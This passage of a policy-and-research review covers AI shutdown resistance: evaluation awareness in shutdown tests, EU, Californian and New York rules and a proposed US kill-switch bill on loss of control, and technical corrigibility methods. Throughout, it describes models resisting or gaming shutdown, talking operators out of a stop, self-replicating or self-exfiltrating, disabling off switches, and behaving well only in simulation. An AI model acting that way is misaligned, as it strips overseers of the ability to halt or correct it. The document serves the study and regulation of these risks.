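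Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In the DeepMind follow-up to the maths experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro often speculated that the shutdown notice was part of a puzzle and that the real challenge was to get round it. A model could therefore resist in a test because it takes the shutdown for a game, but comply in real use, or the reverse.

Telling the model whether the situation is real has had little measurable effect. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that it was operating in the real world, it took risky actions in 21.25% of 400 scenarios, compared with 18.75% when they told it that the scenarios were simulated. The difference of ten scenarios could be due to chance. A model may also disbelieve what the experimenters tell it.

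Tests built from recorded work, such as the SWE-chat sessions, are harder to recognize as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 even before the shutdown request. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.430 before the request and 0.788 after it. The same judges gave transcripts from real use an average of 0.807, so they could hardly distinguish the SWE-chat tests from ordinary work, although the models under test may be better or worse at this than the judges.

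OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh such a result against evidence of evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. ShutdownMod also does not test what an agent does before the stop request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score.

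## How rules for frontier models treat evasion of control

A model's developer is mainly responsible for finding out whether it evades control, and several laws now require this of the developers of the most capable models. The EU's requirement has applied since August 2025, more than two years before the stop-button requirement takes effect. In the load-shedding example, it applies to the firm that trained the agent's underlying model, not to the engineer in the control room.

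### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The Act comes closest to describing a model that resists its operators in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists large-scale risks that general-purpose models could pose. They include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", models that copy themselves or train other models, and the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. The recital says these risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach and depend on factors such as its autonomy and access to tools, but it does not mention stopping a model.

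Article 55 sets out the binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests that try to provoke bad behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider that measured a control problem but did nothing about it would breach the Act. However, Article 55 doesn't prescribe a particular mitigation, so providers may use a stop mechanism or another measure.

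If a provider does too little, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that the provider reduce a risk about which the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, including recalls.

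This power, like the national authorities' power to recall a high-risk system, works only through a company and is too slow to halt a running agent. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before using it.

### How the Code of Practice defines loss of control

Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

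Providers must comply with Article 55, but signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that does not sign must show compliance another way, and even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not listed, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models had the three highest failure rates on Terminal-Bench in the ShutdownMod trials with a signature check.

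Signatories must examine four risks for every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" matters because a model that halts in 49 runs out of 50 is hard to call reliable. The definition applies whatever the cause, though the appendix lists likely ones, such as deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

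Appendix 1.3 lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that may give rise to these risks. Several correspond to things that could go wrong in the electricity network.

| Source of risk in the Code | Kind | Possible form in the control room |
|---|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | Capability | The agent leaves a switching error out of its log |
| Self-replicating, or modifying its own implementation environment | Capability | It starts a second copy, or edits the program that would halt it |
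| Self-reasoning, including knowing when it is under evaluation | Capability | It stops promptly in acceptance tests but not in use |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Capability | It talks the engineer out of pressing stop |
| Harmful resistance to goal modification | Propensity | It keeps to its old priorities after the engineer changes them |
| "Colluding" with other AI systems | Propensity | A monitoring agent covers for it |

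Resistance to shutdown is not on the Code's list of propensities. The nearest entry covers only a model's harmful resistance to having its goals changed. The list is not exhaustive, so a provider that found shutdown resistance in testing could hardly ignore it. But the Code mentions shutting a model down only in its definition of loss of control.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that neither the Code nor California's law defines loss of control completely enough for consistent oversight, and that most existing frameworks focus on faults in the model, such as deception. For AI that a company uses internally, the paper proposes defining loss of control by whether people can still reliably "constrain, audit, reverse, or halt" the changes the AI makes. This definition would cover a model that halts on command but leaves changes nobody can find or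 undo, a case the Code's definition might miss.

### From assessment to withdrawal

Under the Code, a provider has to take loss of control through a fixed process before it places a model on the market:

1. **Scenarios.** The provider works out how people might lose control of this particular model.
2. **Tests.** It evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended testing, and tries to minimise the chance that the model deceives the testers. Independent outside evaluators normally take part. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks.
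3. **Estimate.** It estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be.
4. **Comparison.** It compares the result with risk tiers it has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
5. **Decision.** Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must, "as necessary", restrict the model, keep it off the market, withdraw it or recall it. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development as well as sale, so it could require a provider to suspend training. The provider explains its decision in a report to the AI Office. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

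The provider must do more than study the risk, because a bad result has consequences, but the provider also decides what counts as a bad result. Its tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, while including the model's propensities is optional. The shutdown experiments mostly measured propensities, such as how often a model interfered or carried on when it could have stopped. A provider could define its tiers by whether a model can escape from a secure server, in which case ignoring 10% of stop requests would not necessarily move the model into a higher tier.

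There is a reasonable case for giving a model's capabilities priority over its propensities. Because of evaluation awareness, a low rate of resistance in tests may not carry over to real use, but propensities matter less if the model cannot defeat the controls even when it tries. However, the model may later gain that ability, or may already have it and hide it by deliberately underperforming. The Code accounts for both problems by requiring a safety margin that allows for later improvements in capability, tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, and safeguards that may be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

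The Code's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, releasing the model gradually, and defending against a model's ability to subvert its other safeguards, but they do not include a stop mechanism. One might still be necessary in practice, because a provider that could not shut down its own model would find it difficult to call its loss-of-control risk acceptable, and the Code says that signatories should interpret it in light of its purpose. However, a provider could also call the risk acceptable by arguing that the model is too weak to evade control. That may be true, but the provider would then not have to test a stop mechanism, which it would need if the argument turned out to be wrong.

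The security rules deal with escape more directly. They define insider threats to include AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and require safeguards against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers set in training) out of secure storage. The suggested safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment for running the model. However, a model is exempt from all the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download something better, but it makes less sense for self-exfiltration, because a provider cannot reach even a weaker model on a server it does not control.

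A provider's duty to report an incident depends on whether there was harm or a security breach. The provider has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration. If the load-shedding agent ignored the engineer's stop for a minute and nobody was harmed, the provider would probably not have to file an incident report. If it learned of the episode, it might have to treat it as a near miss and update its report on the model.

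### California and New York

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that several American measures also address loss of control, including California's SB 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

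SB 53 focuses on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

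Because of the words "or user", the third category would cover an agent that ignored the network operator, even if its developer could still cut it off. But the harm thresholds exclude most such cases. If the agent ignored the stop and four dialysis patients came to harm, the incident would fall far short of the 50-person threshold, whereas a blackout of the whole region might exceed the billion-dollar threshold for damage.

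Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to bring it out and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A model that just carries on after a stop request, as most of the non-compliant agents in the smaller set of ShutdownMod trials did, might not count as deceptive.

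SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require them to be able to stop their models, but if a framework promises a shutdown mechanism, that promise is enforceable until the developer revises the framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. Amendments in March 2026 brought its definitions close to California's, including its definition of evading control. The act applies from 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's 2025 version would also have prohibited developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, the nearest equivalent to Measure 4.2, and neither version required a stop function.

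Congress may also limit what the states can do. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but has not published the text.

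### Two bills with a mandatory stop

California came close to requiring a shutdown capability in 2024. Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. A full shutdown meant halting the training, the model and all derivatives of it under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models.

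Limiting the requirement to models under the developer's control was practical, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. Read literally, though, this limit also excluded a copy that had escaped to someone else's server, the case in which a shutdown would matter most. The duty on computing companies might have covered some of those cases.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. Article 14 of the AI Act instead regulates systems by their use. It requires a stop for a small load-shedding program, but not for the largest model if nobody uses it in a high-risk setting.

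Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the newer federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917), on 23 July 2026. Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that this was days after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had compromised Hugging Face. The bill has not become law. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that it was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported plans for a separate Senate bill in September, with no timetable for a vote.

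The bill covers AI systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned the company offering them to others at least $500 million in the previous year. Under the text Lieu published, dated 13 July, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require these companies to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from generating output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

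The department could order any of these steps once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. The first item in the definition is "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" the system. Other items include a model concealing its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Under this bill, shutdown resistance is therefore an incident by itself, even if it harms no one, whereas under the Code and SB 53 an incident mostly has to involve harm, a breach or deception.

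The bill also settles several questions that Perez finds open in the EU Act. It names the official who may order a stop and the event that justifies one. After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. The company can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in effect meanwhile. Defying an emergency order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

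When drafting its rules, the department would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model down or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup. For the electricity network, the backup would be the fixed routine that finishes the load shedding. However, the department would only have to consider these matters, and the bill does not require the halted system to be in a safe state.

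The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, might not have triggered the bill's emergency power. An incident counts only if it occurs "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began inside a test. The department could argue that the agents left the test when they reached the open internet, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved.

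The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect, such as a faulty stop switch, if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A switch that doesn't work for a month offers no protection in that time, so a grace period that might be reasonable for a late form is harder to justify here.

### Whether the frontier rules secure a working stop

Article 14, the Code and SB 53 regulate different things and are based on different expectations of what happens when someone wants to halt an AI system.

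| | Article 14, AI Act | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object regulated | High-risk AI system | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Frontier model, mainly through its large developers |
| Behaviour expected of the system | It can come to a halt in a safe state | No fixed behaviour, but its provider must find the loss-of-control risk acceptable | No fixed behaviour |
| What someone must build or assess | A stop button or similar procedure | An assessment of loss of control, measurable risk tiers, and suitable safeguards | A published framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk |
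| Who can halt | The overseer | The provider, by restricting or withdrawing the model; the Commission can request this under Article 93 | The developer, if it has kept the ability; the law gives no official the power to order it |

Suppose the load-shedding agent starts a second copy of its program on another server, and the copy keeps sending commands after the engineer presses stop. Under the Code, the model's provider should have considered self-replication before release and, if it judged the risk unacceptable, withheld the model or added safeguards. Once the agent is running, the Code mainly provides for monitoring, incident reports and perhaps a later withdrawal. SB 53 adds a published framework and, if the consequences are bad enough, another incident report, but neither SB 53 nor the Code gives the engineer a way to stop the copy.

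The model provider may well be able to stop the agent anyway. If both copies send their requests to the provider's servers through the network operator's account, blocking that account stops both. Companies that sell access to a model have commercial reasons to be able to block accounts, for instance when a customer doesn't pay, so this ability largely exists without the law. The Kill Switch Act would mainly ensure that companies kept it and that a government could order its use. If the agent runs on downloaded weights, the provider has no account to block, and withdrawing the model from sale would not affect the downloaded copy.

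The frontier rules now in force do not guarantee that a model has a working shutdown mechanism. Under the EU's rules, a provider must reduce the risk that a model will evade control, not only study it, and may not proceed if the risk remains unacceptable. The provider must also test the safeguards its decision depends on, including whether anything has circumvented or disabled them. It must therefore test a shutdown mechanism if it relies on one to justify releasing a model, but it need not have one if it relies instead on the model's inability to evade control.

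Lawmakers had some reason to leave this open. A model provider does not know what a safe state is in each customer's operations, and a stop at the level of the model affects all customers, as happened when Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026. The best defence against a model that evades control may also be a sandbox or better training rather than a switch. These are good arguments against prescribing one design, but weaker ones against requiring a provider that hosts its own model to prove that it can cut off a single customer's agent within a stated time. That would cost little and leave other customers' service running.

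The division between model rules and system rules also affects who learns of a problem. The model provider sends its report, with any shutdown test results, to the AI Office, and must publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Article 53 entitles the software company that builds the load-shedding agent to documentation on the model's capabilities and limitations, but the Act's list of what this must contain does not mention how the model responds to being stopped. The software company, which must supply the stop button, may therefore have to find that out for itself.

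## Methods for building systems that accept interruption

An external stop removes an agent's means of resisting interruption but not its incentive to resist. Since about 2010, researchers have also tried to change that incentive, so that an agent that could reach its stop button would leave it alone. Perez, whose project reviewed roughly 130 sources, finds real progress on this problem but no robust solution.

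### Compensating the agent for a stop

The oldest proposal, utility indifference, gives an agent the same expected score whether or not somebody stops it. A fixed reward for being stopped works only while the value of the task stays the same, so utility indifference recalculates the reward as that value changes.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. An AI that valued its own destruction as highly as a successful revolt would have no reason to seize the detonator first, since that would only complicate its plan. Armstrong's method produces this indifference without requiring anyone to understand what the AI wants. The method ties the explosives to a chance event, such as a quantum measurement. It adjusts the AI's utility in worlds where the event happens so that the average there equals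 the average in otherwise identical worlds where it doesn't. Armstrong proves that the AI's decisions before the event then no longer depend on how likely the event is.

Soares and colleagues adapt the method to a shutdown button. Their agent has a normal utility function, U_N, for its task and a second, U_S, that rewards it for switching off.

- If nobody presses the button, the agent scores U_N.
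- If somebody presses it, the agent scores U_S + f, where f = E(U_N, given no press) − E(U_S, given a press).

E is the expected value, given what the agent has done so far. The first part of f gives the agent what it would have got by carrying on, and the second cancels whatever it expects to get from shutting down. In the earlier example, with a job worth 10 points and a 30% chance of a stop, f is 10. Leaving the stop alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, and interfering is still worth 9. If the next job is worth 30, f rises to 30, so leaving the stop alone is worth 30 and interfering is worth 29.

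Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down once it observes a button press and that it will not give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press. They also prove that, before it observes a press, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button.

That last property is a problem because it leaves the agent no reason to prepare for a stop. Suppose the load-shedding agent could use a little computing time to keep its plan in a form that the engineer can take over. This would help only if somebody pressed stop, so the agent would skip it. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the stop button, however bad the result would be by U_S, because f makes up for that loss.

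The agent may also cause its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches. It could instead build an arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and f gives the agent 10 points after tails as well. The arm doubles the agent's expected score without affecting the coin.

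Several later versions fix some of these problems. Causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016, scores the agent in two imagined worlds, one where an outside intervention keeps the button unpressed and one where it holds the button down. The arm then gains nothing, because forcing the button to stay unpressed leaves the coin's odds at fifty-fifty. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find that such an agent prepares for a stop and avoids building helpers that ignore one. But it has no incentive to keep the overseer properly informed, so it might not tell the engineer about a switching error.

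*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) tested another correction function in a toy simulator. Across a large set of worlds, its agent met the demands for corrigibility and did not lobby anyone to change the timing of the button press. But the details of the correction matter a great deal. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version that gives the agent only the reward it would expect from the moment it reaches the button. That agent may still have an incentive to take a route that avoids the button.

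Some distortion of the agent's choices may be unavoidable. A forum post, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, proves that an agent cannot robustly be indifferent to an event such as shutdown and also choose sensibly between bets that don't change the probability of that event. Soares and colleagues had already noted that Armstrong's version avoids the problem involving helpers but leads the agent to take bad gambles.

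### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A designer can't simply write down a correction term for an agent that learns by trial and error. The agent learns the value of its actions from what follows them, including interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it in, so it receives no reward. This lowers the average reward for carrying boxes to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

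Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimated values, one for each action in each situation. After every step they move the estimate for the last action towards a target:

- **Q-learning:** reward + γ × the value of the best action available next
- **Sarsa:** reward + γ × the value of the action that actually comes next

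The number γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a robot enters a corridor with a stop button at the end. Entering earns nothing, carrying on is then worth 10, standing still is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An overseer stops the robot half the time. Q-learning's target is always 0.9 × 10 = 9, because it uses the value of the best action even when the overseer prevents that action. Sarsa's target is 9 when the robot carries on and 0 when the overseer stops it, so its estimate settles around 4.5. If a detour that avoids the button is worth 6, the Sarsa robot learns to take it, while the Q-learning robot learns to use the corridor.

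Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy with another, such as standing still. They call a learner safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, it still learns to act as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning meets this definition and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa meets it after a small change, which is to compute the update target during an interruption using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one forced on it. They prove a similar result for an idealised agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every computable deterministic environment.

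The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of situations and an agent that tries every action in each of them infinitely many times. Constant interruption would prevent that, so the stop signal must sometimes have no effect early in learning, with its reliability rising towards 100% over time. An unreliable stop signal might be tolerable in a simulator, but not in a control room.

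In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) tested four algorithms in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent could disable an off switch on the way to its goal. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which its moves became partly random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
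| Sarsa with an action from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky. They ignore any difference between the action they choose and the action that occurs, whether an overseer or damage causes the difference. To get the right behaviour in both environments, a designer must decide which disturbances the agent should learn from.

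The evolution strategy's behavior was more worrying in a third environment, where a supervisor checked the agent's policy in simulation and aborted the real task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the scoring. The strategy, which tries many variants of a policy and keeps those that score best, learned to do the task as intended in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it. Langlois and Everitt think the Q-learning agent is arguably preferable, despite its lower reward, because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

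With several learners, one agent's interruptions can also affect what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that are enough for safe interruptibility when agents learn about joint actions, but not when each learns independently. Independent learners can still be safely interruptible if they can detect interruptions and ignore the affected observations when learning.

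### Deferring to an overseer who may know better

An agent can also have a positive reason to accept a stop, if it takes the stop as evidence that it was about to do something bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot that wants what the human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

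Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Deferring to a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The off switch is worth 4 points to the robot because it removes the bad outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

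The robot has reason to defer only if it believes the human's decision to press the switch is informed. If it thought the human pressed at random, deferring would be worth only a fraction of 4, and bypassing the switch would be better. The engineer who stops the agent because of the dialysis clinic fits this assumption, since the engineer knows something relevant that the agent has missed.

Real overseers make mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.2 × (−20) × e = 8 − 12e. Deferring beats acting at once only if e is below one third. This limit is much stricter when the robot is more confident. If the robot puts the chance that the action is good at 99%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only to a human who errs less than about 2% of the time.

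| Human's error rate | Value of deferring, robot 80% sure | Value of deferring, robot 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.00 | 9.90 |
| 1% | 7.88 | 9.80 |
| 10% | 6.80 | 8.89 |
| 40% | 3.20 | 5.86 |
| *Acting at once* | *4.00* | *9.70* |

People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the constant error rate with a model in which the human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the human in the example approves the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and deferring is worth about 5.4. With β at 20, the figures are 62% and 27%, and deferring is worth 3.9, slightly less than acting at once. They add that it would be irresponsible to give a toddler a stop button in a driverless car taking the child to preschool.

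Later work generalised the result without removing this weakness. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. The paper warns against building AI on models that ignore uncertainty.

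Learning is therefore a problem for this approach. An agent gains less from asking as it learns more about what people want, and if its starting assumptions were wrong, it may become confidently mistaken. Carey and Everitt point out that this undermines corrections when they matter most. Soares and colleagues give an example of an agent that aims for people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

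An agent that is right about what people want may still leave them without control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and then does the opposite of what the user said. The user gets the result they wanted, but the chatbot would fail a user who simply wished to be obeyed.

### Comparing only runs of equal length

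Thornley's theorems assume that an agent can compare any two prospects. Thornley's proposal drops that assumption for runs of different lengths. The fact-discovering agent would still prefer four facts to three if both runs were short, but it would have no preference between three facts in a short run and any number in a long one. This differs from ordinary indifference, because adding a fact to the long run doesn't make the agent prefer it.

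In the earlier example, interfering with the stop guarantees a full run worth 9, while leaving the stop alone gives either a full run worth 10 or a shorter run. Both options can produce a full run, but only one can produce a shorter run. An agent that compares only runs of the same length therefore compares 10 with 9 and leaves the stop alone, however likely the stop is. If interfering didn't reduce the value of a full run, the agent would have no preference and might do either.

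Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) that train agents to behave this way. The agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and they can lengthen the game by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. The training reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length over a series of rounds, so the agent does best by varying the length and collecting as many coins as it can within each. The experimenters used two measures:

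- **Neutrality** is −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l), where P(l) is the probability that the run has length l. It is highest when all the available lengths are equally likely.
- **Usefulness** is Σ P(l) × (coins the agent expects to collect at length l ÷ the most any policy could expect at that length).

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both. This is good evidence that a learner can acquire this unusual pattern of preferences, but weaker evidence about shutdown, because a neutral agent in the grid still delays its shutdown in many runs. The safety argument also depends on the claim that an agent would lose something by resisting a real stop, and would then hold back as the theory predicts.

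Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality can hurt an agent's performance. Suppose the most an agent can collect is 1 coin in a short run and 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent always chooses the long run and collects 10. A perfectly neutral agent chooses it half the time and averages 5.5, yet its Usefulness is 1, the maximum, because it collects as many coins as possible at each length. The more coins the long run offers, the more the neutral agent forgoes. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who decides not to pay taxes because they will be richer whether or not they end up in jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

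The agent is safe because it shares the flaw in the tax dodger's reasoning and ignores its own influence on what happens next. But confining this effect to shutdown is difficult. A load-shedding agent with no preference about length might choose the best two-minute plan as readily as the best ten-minute plan, and the network needs the ten-minute one. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that Usefulness differs from everyday usefulness. Thorstad considers the loss a high "safety tax" and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how serious shutdown resistance turns out to be.

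### Giving the stop absolute priority

A penalty for disobedience stops working once the task is valuable enough. A penalty of 3 points would deter the agent from interfering in the earlier example, but if the task were worth 1,000 points, the agent would gain 299 by interfering.

One method is to rank obedience above the task. Ordinary utilities are "Archimedean", which means that enough of one good always makes up for the loss of another. With a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of finished work makes up for disobeying a single stop command. The simplest kind works like alphabetical order, in that the agent compares two options by obedience first and by task performance only if they tie.

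*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines such rankings with ideas from the off-switch game. Its model attaches a shutdown instruction to every act. The robot aims to satisfy human preferences, and it can carry out the current act, defer to the human, block its own shutdown or cause it. The model also requires people's preferences about the task to be independent of their preferences about the shutdown instruction.

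If an agent's top-priority rule is only to obey stop requests, the agent can satisfy it by making sure that no request ever arrives, so the rule must also cover attempts to prevent or provoke one. An agent that put obedience strictly first would also abandon its whole task to reduce the chance of a missed stop from one in a million to one in two million. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" could spend its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. The load-shedding agent might spend the critical minute testing its connection to the button while the line overheats. Designers could let the agent ignore very small risks, but they would then have to choose the threshold, which brings back part of the trade-off.

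Carey and Everitt take a similar approach with constraints. Their agent pursues its task as well as it can, subject to three conditions:

- **Obedience:** when told to shut down, it does so, along with any helpers it has created.
- **Vigilance:** it leaves the overseer able to recognise when a stop would be better than carrying on, and to order one.
- **Caution:** stopping it does no harm on balance.

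Carey and Everitt prove that an agent that meets all three conditions does people no harm on average. The caution condition closes a loophole that the other two leave open, in which an agent makes itself so indispensable that a sensible overseer never dares to stop it. It is also close to the AI Act's idea of a safe state. A load-shedding agent that would black out the region if stopped halfway could be perfectly obedient and still fail the caution condition. A fixed routine ready to take over would help it pass. Carey and Everitt mention an electricity network as a case in which switching the system off directly may be dangerous. They write that the agent should ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly hand control back.

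They acknowledge a weakness in this method. Vigilance and caution depend on what is actually good for people, and a designer who could specify that would have much less need for a stop button. They suggest approximations, such as favouring actions with small or reversible effects and having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the overseer. It is still unclear how close these come to meeting the full conditions.

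### Agents that aim to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson propose shutdown-seeking AI, an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. The designers keep the off switch out of its reach and press it once the agent has done something useful, so the agent works in order to be switched off. Such an agent has no reason to copy itself or to outlast its operators. It also acts as a tripwire, because if it becomes able to break through its barriers, it will shut itself down, which alerts its developers.

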